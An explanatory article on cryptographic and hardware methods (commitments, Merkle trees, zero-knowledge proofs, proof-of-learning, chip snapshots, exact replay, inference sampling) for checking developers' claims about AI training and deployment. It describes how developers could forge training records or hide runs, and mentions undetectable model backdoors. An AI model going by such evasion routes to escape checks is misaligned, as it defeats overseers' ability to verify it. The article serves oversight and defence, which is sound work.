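# Cryptographic and hardware methods for verifying claims about AI systems

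## What cryptography lets an outsider check about an AI system

Cryptographic and hardware verification methods let a company or a state show an outsider that a claim about an AI system is true without handing over the system. The claim might be that a particular model answered a query, or that a training run used only the data its developer declared. Most of the methods come from cryptography, the study of how to protect and check information when other parties may be hostile. The rest rely on features of computer chips and data centres. These methods matter for AI oversight because developers hold most of the evidence about their own systems and have reasons to keep much of it secret.

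A case from November 2026 shows the difficulty of checking a claim when the evidence is confidential. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks with internal data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speed-up to AI itself. The finding mattered because the public learns about the technology and its risks mainly from the companies, as Chan and Huamani (2026) observed in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that the company removed "a majority of the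 evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but it could not show readers the evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) assumed that METR had a stronger case than it was free to make public, and endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. The missing evidence matters most where evaluator and company disagree. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers have only the two organisations' word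 to judge who was right.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their reasoned conclusions because some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Under this arrangement, the public has to trust the evaluator instead of the company and gets nothing it can check itself.

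The party making a claim about a model or a computation is called the prover, and the party checking it is called the verifier. Here Anthropic was the prover and METR the verifier. METR's readers might also have wanted to verify the claim, but they had almost nothing to check it with. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, applies the same terms to states that have signed an agreement, and describes a tradeoff between transparency and security that recurs throughout the history of arms control. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, partly because effective checks would have required inspectors to gather information on civilian biotechnology, including trade secrets. The tradeoff gets worse the more a check reveals beyond the point at issue. A mechanism that demonstrated compliance and revealed nothing else might avoid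 the tradeoff entirely, and cryptography comes closer to that than any inspector can.

### Cheap to check, infeasible to fake

A completed sudoku takes a minute to check and perhaps an hour to produce. Cryptography widens that gap until checking takes a fraction of a second and cheating would take more computing power than exists in the world. An outsider with a laptop can then check a much richer party's claims, because that party's extra resources do not help it cheat.

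Checking a proof that a computation was correct typically takes much less work than repeating the computation, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, and a forger has only a negligible chance of success. Producing the proof may take an honest prover a lot of extra computation. The claim that forging a proof would take an impossible amount of work assumes that the underlying problems are hard. Nobody has proved this, but cryptographers rely on it because long and determined attempts to solve the problems have failed.

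### Hashes, commitments, Merkle trees and signatures

The basic tool is the cryptographic hash, a function that turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 gives 256 bits, or 32 bytes, whether the input is a single word or all the weights of a large model (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). Changing one bit of the input flips about half the bits of the output. A hash is useful as evidence because nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint. The best general attack is to try inputs until two fingerprints match, which takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts for SHA-256. A machine making 10²¹ attempts a second would need around ten billion years.

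A hash can identify only exact copies of a model. If a developer slightly changes a single weight, the model behaves the same, but its new hash looks unrelated to the old one. Harack and colleagues point out that recognising near-identical models is a very different problem when their owner may be trying to disguise them.

A commitment uses a hash, or fingerprint, to fix data in advance. The prover publishes the hash and keeps the data private. Later, the prover opens the commitment by revealing the data, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published hash. A commitment must be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning the prover cannot open it to a different value (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*).

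A bare hash is binding but does not always hide the committed value. If a developer commits to a test score between 0.0 and 100.0, a rival can hash all 1,001 possible scores in well under a second and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by attaching a long random string to the score before hashing, then revealing both when opening the commitment.

A company in Anthropic's position could publish a commitment, in the form of a 32-byte hash, to each document that it shows an evaluator but withholds from everyone else. Readers would learn nothing about the documents from the hashes when they were published. But if a court or regulator obtained the documents years later, it could confirm that they were identical to the ones the evaluator had read, provided the evaluator had checked the hashes at the time.

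Opening a commitment to a whole training set reveals the whole training set, which the prover usually wants to avoid. A Merkle tree solves this problem. For a dataset of 2²⁰ items, about a million, the prover hashes each item, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which halves the number of hashes. After 20 rounds of pairing, one hash remains. This hash, called the root, commits the prover to every item and its position.

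If the verifier asks for item number 700,000, the prover sends the item and 20 hashes, one from each level of the tree, starting with the neighbour of the item's own hash, then the neighbour of the hash above it, and so on up. The verifier hashes the item, combines the result with the first neighbour and hashes again, and after 20 such steps compares the result with the root. The 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, at 32 bytes each. Without the tree, the verifier would need the hashes of all the items, about 34 megabytes. For a dataset a thousand times larger, the prover would send only ten more hashes. To pass off a different item, the prover would have to find two inputs with the same hash at some step. Harack and colleagues consider this a good arrangement for both parties, since the prover reveals a very small part of its private data and the verifier gains reliable evidence about a far larger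 body of it.

To show who made the commitment, the prover adds a digital signature. It creates the signature with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key, which the prover publishes, can check it. Under the common standard of security, an attacker who has collected the prover's signatures on many other messages still cannot feasibly produce a valid one on a new message. A developer that signs its Merkle root cannot disown it later. If it signs one root for a regulator and another for a foreign inspector, both supposedly for the same dataset, the two signatures together prove the deceit. A chip can also hold a private key and use it to sign a report of the code and data loaded on it, which is called attestation.

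Authentic data can still be false. Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that fetches a New York weather report from a particular website. Cryptography can guarantee that the report came from that site, but not that the report is correct.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A Merkle tree still reveals the items that the verifier picks. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this disclosure too, by convincing the verifier that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

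A standard classroom example helps explain this seemingly paradoxical idea. A colour-blind man holds two balls that look the same to him, and a woman says that one is red and the other green. To test her, he shows her the balls, puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. She then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly in 20 rounds out of 20 would be about one in a million. If she is right every time, the man is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

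Balan and colleagues define a zero-knowledge proof by three properties, and the game has all of them. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement; a woman who sees the colours answers correctly every time. Soundness means that a false statement passes only with negligible probability; each further round of the game halves a cheat's chance of passing. Zero knowledge means that the exchange reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. This holds in the game because the man always knew whether he had swapped the balls. He could have written the whole conversation himself, so he cannot have learned anything about the colours from it.

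Working systems differ from the game in ways that matter to an overseer. Many are non-interactive, so the prover writes one proof that any number of verifiers can check later without asking questions. Many are also succinct, with proofs that are short and quick to check. In some, soundness holds only against a prover with limited computing power, and specialists call these "arguments" instead of proofs. Some schemes need a trusted setup, in which a third party generates unbiased public data at the start. The security of every later proof depends on this setup, so two rival states would have to agree on who runs it.

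For an AI system, the statement is typically "I know a set of weights whose hash is c, and running them on input x gives output y." The verifier sees c, x and y, but not the weights. The prover has to show that it knows the weights, because the verifier would learn nothing from a proof that they merely exist. There are vastly more possible strings than hashes, so some string with the hash c almost certainly exists whatever c is.

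A customer who reaches a model only over the internet could use such a proof to check that the provider has not substituted a cheaper one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype for this purpose. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. Such proofs cover one stage of a model's life. In 2025, Balan and colleagues knew of no system that linked the stages so that a user could trace an answer back through the model to the data and algorithm that produced it.

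### Sampling, and an opponent who fears exposure

Proving every step of a large computation is expensive, and for many claims a verifier can manage with spot checks. Suppose the prover has committed to a long record of steps, a fraction f of which is false, and the verifier checks k of them at random. A single check misses with probability 1 − f, and all k miss with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The chance of detecting at least one false step is therefore

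1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of the steps in a record are wrong (f = 1%) and an outsider checks 300 at random (k = 300), the chance of finding at least one wrong step is about 95%. This chance doesn't depend on the record's length, so 300 checks work as well for a billion steps as for a million. In a Merkle tree of a million steps, the paths for all 300 checked steps total 192 kilobytes, not counting the steps themselves.

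Sampling works less well when f, the fraction of steps that are false, is small. To have a 95% chance of catching a false step, the verifier needs roughly 3/f checks, which is 3,000 if one step in a thousand is false. If only one step in a million is false, 300 checks have about a 0.03% chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore better suited to violations that require many false steps. A developer might try to hide a large training run by splitting it into a thousand small jobs, but Harack and colleagues argue that random tests of small jobs would be enough to catch a major attempt of this kind. Sampling would probably miss a single false step that did decisive damage.

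The 95% also requires that the prover fixed the record before learning which steps the verifier would pick, which the commitment ensures, and that checking a false step always reveals it as false. If checking a false step reveals it only half the time, the same 300 checks give 78%.

A one-in-twenty chance of cheating undetected would be unacceptable in online banking, but whether it is tolerable in AI oversight depends on the adversary. Cryptographers have traditionally designed for one of two kinds. A semi-honest adversary follows the rules but tries to learn from what it sees, while a malicious adversary may do anything. Protection against malicious adversaries is strong but tends to be inefficient. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell proposed an intermediate kind, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but does not want to get caught. They believe this describes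 many business, political and diplomatic settings, where exposure brings embarrassment and a lost reputation.

Their definition includes a deterrence factor, ε, which is the minimum probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat. The probability is measured per attempt rather than over all runs, because someone who cheats in one run out of a hundred can be caught in at most one run out of a hundred. In their basic protocol, one party prepares two encrypted copies of a program, and the other opens one at random to check that it is correct before they use the remaining copy. If one copy has been tampered with, the check finds it half the time, so ε is 1/2. Using ten copies raises ε to 9/10. The most efficient variant takes only twice the work of a protocol that assumes a semi-honest opponent. The drawback is that an adversary who cheats and isn't caught gets what it wanted.

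The detection probability ε needed to deter cheating depends on the stakes. If undetected cheating would bring a gain G and exposure a loss L, a rational actor will not cheat when εL is greater than (1 − ε)G. At 95% detection, that deters any violation whose gain is less than 19 times the loss. This seems sufficient for a company with a licence and customers to lose, but less reliable against a government that expects a decisive military advantage from a secret model or doubts that anyone would punish it.

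Deterrence also requires that a failed check be strong evidence of cheating. Aumann and Lindell's protocols must not accuse a party that didn't cheat. In a data centre, however, a faulty memory chip can also cause a mismatch, and a prover who can plausibly blame the hardware is less deterred from cheating.

### What the prover never committed

All of these tools can verify only data and computations to which the prover has committed. A developer can prove beyond reasonable doubt that one model came from a declared dataset while training a second, undisclosed model in another building. In the METR case, Anthropic supplied the data. Commitments could show that nobody altered that data afterwards, but not that it was complete.

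Harack and colleagues trace this to an asymmetry in the burden of proof. A state can show that it has an AI capability by using it, but it will struggle to show that it lacks one or that it has no hidden team at work. Their partial remedy relies on computing power being finite. The more of the known supply a prover accounts for, the less can remain for undeclared work. Secret chip production would undermine this accounting by adding computing power outside the known supply.

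Even in a committed dataset, it is harder to prove that a document is absent than that it is present. A Merkle path shows that a document is in the training set. To prove absence, the prover has to sort the items, prove that they are sorted, and open the two adjacent items between which the document would fall.

A proof is also only as informative as the statement someone chose to prove. According to METR, much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were left with significant uncertainty. Cryptography could have certified every number in that evidence, but it would not have resolved how to interpret them.

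Cryptography protects a verifier by making cheating computationally infeasible, but it can also make some kinds of oversight infeasible. Theoretical results indicate that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are some kinds of model in which a developer can plant a backdoor that no feasible inspection would find. They also indicate that, for some models, no filter that uses much less computation than the model itself can stop every harmful request.

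## Proof-of-learning: checking a training run by replaying parts of it

A training run lends itself to spot checks because it is a long series of small steps, each of which depends only on the weights it starts from, a batch of data and a few settings. The model begins as a set of random weights. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples, works out how a small change in each weight would affect the model's errors on that batch, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces them:

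Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η∇Lₜ

Here Wₜ is the weights after t steps, ∇Lₜ is the gradient (the direction in which the errors grow fastest), and η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. Anyone who has the weights at step t, the batch and the settings can repeat the step and compare the result with the weights the developer recorded. A proof-of-learning is a record that makes this comparison possible.

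### The original scheme

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed the method for two commercial problems: showing who trained a model that someone may have stolen, and checking the work of hired computers that each do part of a training run. The prover keeps a log during training. Every k steps it saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. It also records which examples went into each batch, a hash of each batch, and settings such as the learning rate. It then encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, which stops anyone else from copying the log and claiming to have had it first.

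The verifier checks the log in four steps:

1. Test whether the starting weights look like a random draw from the distribution that the prover named. If the prover started from an existing model, that model needs a valid log of its own.
2. For each epoch (one pass through the training data), measure how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints, and select the Q intervals with the largest moves.
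3. For each selected interval, load the checkpoint at its start, check the data against the logged hashes, and retrain for k steps.
4. Measure the distance between the resulting weights and the logged checkpoint at the end of the interval. If it exceeds a tolerance δ, reject the log.

Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest weight updates because honest training tends to proceed in small steps, so a fabricated part of the log should contain an unusually large update. This saves work, but the formula for random spot checks no longer applies because the prover can predict which updates the verifier will check.

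If an epoch has S steps, the prover saves a checkpoint every k steps, and the verifier replays Q of the intervals between checkpoints per epoch, then the verifier repeats a fraction Qk/S of the training. The experiments used 390 steps per epoch, so with a checkpoint every 39 steps and one replayed interval per epoch, the verifier would do a tenth of the prover's work. The prover would have to store ten checkpoints per epoch instead of the one that developers commonly keep. With Q fixed, halving k would halve the verifier's work but double the storage.

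The verifier also sees a lot of the training data. Over E epochs, the prover must hand over an expected share of 1 − (1 − Qk/S)ᴱ of the dataset. In the example above, that is 10% for one epoch and practically all of it for the 200 epochs in the experiments.

### The tolerance

The scheme needs a tolerance because a replay never lands exactly on the logged weights. To see how large the error gets, Jia and colleagues compared it with a reference distance, the distance between two models that had the same design and training data but different random starts. For a small image classifier, replaying a single step gave an error of about 0.1% of the reference distance. Replaying the whole run of 78,000 steps gave 96%. In other words, a faithful repetition of the run ended up nearly as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. Replaying one epoch at a time kept the error well below that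 level, which leaves room for a tolerance:

largest honest replay error < δ < reference distance

The check accepts any set of weights within a distance δ of the replayed result, whereas a hash would accept only one exact set. For a model with billions of weights, an enormous number of sets fall within that tolerance. No one can calculate the right δ in advance because it depends on the hardware, the model's design, the data, the interval between checkpoints and the learning settings. The verifier therefore has to calibrate it for each kind of run, probably with the prover's help. If δ is too small, honest provers fail and a failed check is poor evidence of cheating, while a δ that is too large lets more cheating go undetected.

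Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log takes at least as much work as training the model. They supported this by analysing particular forgery strategies, such as running the training backwards from the final weights. This does not establish soundness, which would require the claim to hold for every strategy, including those nobody has thought of yet. Other researchers later forged logs that passed the checks. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, attribute this weakness to the errors that make replay inexact.

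Nobody has found a proof of soundness since. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a review of the field by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), still describes checkpoint replay as low-overhead but backed only by statistical guarantees. A passed check is therefore evidence that the log is roughly right, and a regulator would be wrong to treat it like a valid signature.

### Snapshots taken by the chips

A log describes how one model was trained, but a regulator also needs to know whether the logs account for what the developer's chips did. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to connect logs to chip activity. The firmware of each data-centre chip (the built-in software that controls it) would interrupt the chip at random moments and hash the part of the model's weights in its memory. The chip would store the hash where only the firmware can write, and the developer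 would keep the weights. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in other weights just before each snapshot.

Each chip holds only a fragment of a large model, but that fragment can identify the training run that produced it. A fragment has millions or billions of values, and two different runs will practically never produce the same fragment.

Inspectors would examine a random sample of the chips, confirm the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For every hash, the prover would have to supply a training transcript (the data in order, the settings and the checkpoints) that produces weights with that hash. Inspectors would draw the sample from a register of chip owners, kept up to date from the factory onwards, which would also make it harder to hide a training run on chips they don't know about.

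The sampling formula also gives the number of inspections, with the fraction of false steps replaced by the fraction of chips that hold evidence. A run that takes H operations over T days, on chips that each perform a operations per day, occupies at least H/(aT) chips. Shavit considered an owner of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips that each take a snapshot every ten days on average. He calculated that, to have a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days, inspectors would need to examine about 24,300 chips a year if the run were the size of GPT-3's (3 × 10²³ operations), but only 771 if it were about 10²⁵ operations. Larger runs are easier to catch because they leave traces on more chips. For a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimated that 232 inspectors could catch runs of 10²⁵ operations, compared with the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency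 had in 2021.

This approach has serious practical gaps. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. Firmware can't easily distinguish AI training from other work such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips the prover lets the verifier monitor.

The proposal also depends on telling a true transcript from a false one, which is harder in AI oversight than in the setting Jia and colleagues designed their scheme for. Their forger is a thief who doesn't know how the model was trained and wants to spend less than the training cost. In AI oversight, the forger could be the developer, who has the true transcript and might willingly pay for twice the computation to hide what the run contained. Shavit named this harder problem Proof-of-Training-Transcript and left it unsolved. He did see one advantage for the verifier,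 because the prover has to commit to a transcript before knowing which tests the verifier will apply. The verifier can therefore keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. Secret tests may well deter a prover who fears exposure, but they are an awkward basis for a treaty, since a state accused of failing one would demand to see it.

### Cheaper tests of a transcript

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses a slightly narrower task, called Proof-of-Training-Data. The prover must show that the declared dataset produced the model, and the verifier must catch any forger with feasible resources, however much of them it is willing to use. The verifier runs tests that need little compute on every segment of the transcript and replays only the segments that look suspicious.

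One test relies on short-term memorisation. A model does better on examples it has just trained on than on new ones, and this advantage fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues measure the memorisation of an example d at a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

where the loss is a measure of the model's error. If a segment of the transcript is genuine, M should jump for that segment's data at the checkpoint that follows it. They trained a version of the language model GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (weights) for 18,000 steps, saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and found the jump where they expected it. They found it too in Pythia, a family of public models whose makers had published the exact order of the training data. The effect was clearer in larger models, up to the one billion parameters they tested, but weaker towards the end of training,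 when the learning rate is low. The test needs only 1% of the data in each segment.

Another safeguard ties the order of the data to its content. The prover hashes every example, then hashes those hashes together with a short random number. The result seeds a public random generator that determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. Changing one bit of one example would scramble the entire order. So if the checkpoints fit the declared order, the prover could not feasibly have found a different dataset after training and passed it off as the original.

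In experiments on GPT-2, these tools exposed transcripts that joined two separate runs and transcripts with made-up checkpoints. They also detected a trainer secretly skipping as little as 5% of a segment's data. Undeclared extra data was harder to find, since a verifier can't test for memorisation of examples it doesn't know about. But when Choi and colleagues added 50% more text of the same kind to one segment, or 5% more data in the form of computer code, the weights moved unusually far there, and a replay confirmed the mismatch. The new tests took 1.3% as much computation as training, not counting any replay.

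The tools would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, so Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot detect copyright violations or a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). The tools can support a claim about what most of the training data was, but not a claim that a small set of forbidden documents was absent. The method also requires the prover to know the data in advance, so it cannot be used for reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts at a task. This gap is growing because developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning for their models' abilities.

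Confidentiality is also a problem, because the verifier sees the data, weights and code. Shavit suggests running the checks on a cluster that both parties trust, with no outside connection, as do Choi and colleagues. The prover would give the verifier only hashes and load the matching data and weights inside the cluster.

### Why a replay is inexact, and what exactness costs

Replay is inexact because computers store most numbers to a fixed number of significant digits and round after every operation, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

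A graphics processor (GPU), the usual type of chip for training, splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads. The order in which it combines their results depends on how many cores it has, how its memory works and sometimes which thread finishes first. Srivastava and colleagues used the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings on three types of Nvidia GPU, and still got different models. Each difference is tiny, but every later step builds on it.

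If replay were exact, the verifier wouldn't need a tolerance, which is the weakest part of proof-of-learning. The prover would publish a hash of each checkpoint, and the verifier would check whether the hash of the replayed weights matched it. The verifier would still depend on sampling for the intervals it doesn't replay.

Exactness would also reduce the verifier's work. One copy of the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, takes up about 810 gigabytes. If the prover keeps a copy every 1,000 steps of a 100,000-step run, it needs 81 terabytes of storage. That is modest for a large data centre, but each check then requires the verifier to repeat 1% of the run, which for this model is more computation than the entire training of GPT-3. Keeping a copy at every step would reduce the check to a single step but take 81 petabytes.

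With exact replay, the prover could publish a 32-byte hash of the weights at every step, keep only the 100 copies, and regenerate whatever weights the verifier asks for. The verifier would then repeat only one step per check. To answer 300 random checks, the prover would have to repeat about two-thirds of the run, or about 14% if it kept ten times as many copies.

Exact replay looked out of reach in 2021. Jia and colleagues tried the deterministic settings of a standard software library on their small classifier. The settings reduced the error over a whole run from 96% to 57% of the reference distance, but they required much more computation and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. They didn't help on a larger network.

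More recent results are much better. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang measured how much slower training becomes when it has to be exactly replayable, as groundwork for a system of zero-knowledge proofs described in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s and fixed the order of operations in each part of the computation. This made training 1.6% slower with text sequences of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), 3.9% slower with 4,096 and 8.2% slower with 8,192. Most of the slowdown came from attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others.

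Communication between chips may be a bigger obstacle. In that test, the chips exchanged weights and gradients in a way that is easy to make exactly repeatable with almost no overhead. The largest runs also split individual layers between chips, which must then add up their partial results at every layer. For messages over 128 megabytes, the fast method of adding these results did not give repeatable sums, and the two settings that did reduced bandwidth by 64% and 89%.

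Training would not take several times as long, because chips can often compute and communicate at the same time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues thought that the better setting could add 6 to 10% to the time of each step, possibly much less, but they had not measured it in a complete training run. They expect purpose-written software could eliminate most of the slowdown. Until someone builds and tests such software, it is unknown how much supporting exact replay would slow training with the methods developers use for their largest models.

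### Exact replay on different chips

Fixing the order of operations on one type of chip helps only a verifier who has the same type. Srivastava and colleagues found a way for two parties with different GPUs to get identical results. Both compute with 64-bit numbers and round each intermediate result to 32 bits, which usually removes the discrepancies between chips because they affect only the last digits. Occasionally a value lies so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one chip rounds up and the other rounds down. The trainer logs which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor copies those decisions. With this method they reproduced the training of an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a GPT-2 model with 117 million, bit for bit, across three types of GPU.

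*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) fixes the order of additions instead. Its software library, RepOps, lets the chip work on many entries of a matrix in parallel but makes it add up the terms of each entry in a set order. This avoids the rounding log, which Arun and colleagues put at 18 megabytes per training step for GPT-2, and it doesn't depend on discrepancies staying in the last digits. But the chip loses some of its parallelism, and the resulting slowdown varies a great deal with the hardware.

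| Method | Model and hardware | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, same type of chip (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Llama 7B, eight H100s | 1.6–8.2% |
| Logged rounding decisions (Srivastava and colleagues) | GPT-2 | 20–40% |
| Fixed order, any chip (Arun and colleagues) | Llama 1B, one A100 with 40 GB | 67% |
| Fixed order, any chip (Arun and colleagues) | Llama 8B, fine-tuning only, one A100 with 80 GB | 126% |
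| Fixed order, any chip (Arun and colleagues) | Llama 1B, one T4 with 16 GB | 374% |

The RepOps figures are for 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, but developers mostly train large models with 16-bit or smaller numbers on thousands of chips. Arun and colleagues left training on several GPUs to future work.

### Refereed replay

Once honest replays agree exactly, a verifier with very little computing power can settle a dispute between two parties who have a lot of it. Suppose two companies report different results from the same declared training program. Both started from the same weights, so there must be a first step at which their records differ. The verifier only has to find that step and repeat it.

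The simplest way to find the first step where the two parties' weights differ is bisection. The referee asks both parties for the hash of their weights halfway through the run. If the hashes match, the first difference is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. The referee then repeats the question on that half, and so on. For a run of a million steps, 20 questions are enough.

Verde, the protocol by Arun and colleagues, uses fewer rounds by comparing several checkpoints at a time. With 20 checkpoints per round, five rounds would cover a million steps, and each party would rerun less than 6% of its training to produce the finer checkpoints. With 100 checkpoints per round, each party would rerun about 1%, but storage for an 8-billion-parameter model would rise from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

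A single step of a large model may still be too much for the referee to run. Verde therefore continues the search inside the step, which consists of a known sequence of operations such as matrix multiplications. Both parties send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation, and the referee finds the first operation where their hashes differ. If the parties disagree about the inputs, the referee determines who is right from hashes they committed to earlier. If they agree on the inputs but not the output, the referee runs that one operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

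The referee will accept the correct result as long as at least one party is honest, but it may accept a false one if they all lie. At least two parties have to do the whole computation, and making it reproducible adds more work. Arun and colleagues put the total at less than ten times the computation needed to run the program once, compared with at least 10,000 times for cryptographic proofs. That may be reasonable for a customer who pays to have a small model fine-tuned, but it is hard to imagine for a training run that costs $100 million, and a developer would be reluctant to give a second company its data and code.

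For AI oversight, refereed replay looks useful for settling disputes about an audit. Srivastava and colleagues describe a scheme with a trainer, an auditor who repeats the training, and a judge who can do only a small amount of computation. An auditor who accuses the trainer of cheating must show the judge exactly where their two records diverge. A trainer who refuses to supply a requested hash in time fails the audit. The auditor repeats the whole run, but the same procedure would work for a sampled segment, which would be more affordable for a regulator. It would protect developers from careless or malicious accusations, and would prevent them from dismissing a mismatch by saying that replays always differ a little.

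A developer could still blame a faulty chip for a failed check. Exact replay makes that excuse more plausible, because any hardware error causes a failure, while a tolerance would have allowed small ones. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list how to distinguish these faults from deliberate cheating as an open question for their own design. Refereed replay at least identifies the operation that went wrong. An isolated error would be easy to excuse, but it would be harder to excuse a series of errors that all served the developer's interests.

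### What is deployable now

Developers could start keeping verifiable records today, at any scale. They already save checkpoints during large runs, and with little extra effort they could also record the random seeds and the order of the data, and publish a commitment to all of it. Shavit recommended in 2023 that responsible companies do this before any regulator required it. They have good reason to start early, because nobody can create a trustworthy commitment to a run after it has finished.

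Checking the records is feasible for much smaller models than the ones regulators worry about most. The memorisation tests have worked on language models with up to a billion parameters. They would suit cases where the developer cooperates and the claim is false only if a large part of the record is false. Exact replay has worked at 7 billion parameters on eight identical chips, and at 1 to 8 billion on single chips of different types. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 16,384 H100s. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware-based methods for AI governance and puts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature. It also notes that regulators in the EU, the UK and the US have relied on developers' own reports of how much computing they used.

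A regulator could afford enough computing power to replay many steps of a large training run. One step of a 100,000-step run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B takes roughly 4 × 10²⁰ operations, which a hundred H100s could do in a little over an hour at peak speed. But to get exactly the same result, the regulator's hundred chips would have to add up every sum in the same order as the developer's 16,384 chips, and nobody has yet demonstrated this. In the meantime, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could rerun a chosen segment on its own cluster, saving checkpoints at closer intervals, and that the two sides could repeat this until the remaining piece is small enough for the verifier to check.

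## Checking a model's outputs by recomputing a sample

Recomputing a model's outputs is much easier than recomputing its training. Generating a 500-token answer with Llama 3.1 405B takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of what one step of its training took. A verifier that has the model can therefore rerun many answers in full and check whether each one came from the claimed weights and prompt.

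Customers care about this claim because large models are expensive to run and nobody outside the provider can see what runs on its machines. A provider might quietly switch to a smaller model, or to a quantised copy, which stores each weight in, say, 4 bits instead of 16. That cuts the memory needed to about a quarter but usually lowers quality somewhat. Regulators care because safety tests apply only to the version that was tested. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that proof of which version is running would show whether it is the one outside evaluators examined or a modified one to which their results no longer apply.

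Honest mistakes can have the same effect as cheating. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that stopped the model's most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. Some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

Anthropic publicly committed to work on this problem in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals. One goal was a prototype of "provable inference", a way to sign outputs so that they can be attributed to a specific set of weights. In an update of 19 October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met the goal with a prototype that runs on production traffic. While building it, the company began signing all the token traffic inside its own systems, which revealed one rare, harmless glitch. It now calls the project "inference verification", because it believes several methods could give high assurance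 and "provable" suggested too narrow an approach. Customers and regulators still have to trust the company's account of the result for production traffic.

### Rerunning a logged answer

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a sampling program then picks one token partly at random. The program generates this randomness from a starting number, the seed, so anyone with the seed can reproduce it. In one common method, the Gumbel-max trick, the program adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total:

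total for token i = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the token's logit, gᵢ is the random number the seed determines for that token, and T is the temperature, which controls how varied the text is.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe a system that uses the seed to check a company's own servers:

1. A gateway between the servers and the outside world logs every prompt and output, with the seed and the exact versions of the model and code.
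2. The verifier picks some of the logged answers at random, and the servers cannot find out which.
3. A separate, trusted machine feeds each prompt and answer through the same model and computes the logits at every position.
4. The machine uses the seed to work out which token the program should have picked at each position, and compares it with the logged token.
5. It scores each mismatch by how easily honest numerical noise could have caused it. If the scores over many tokens are too high, it raises an alarm.

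Either the user must supply the seed or the provider must commit to it in advance. Otherwise, the provider could generate text with another model and then search for a seed that makes the text pass.

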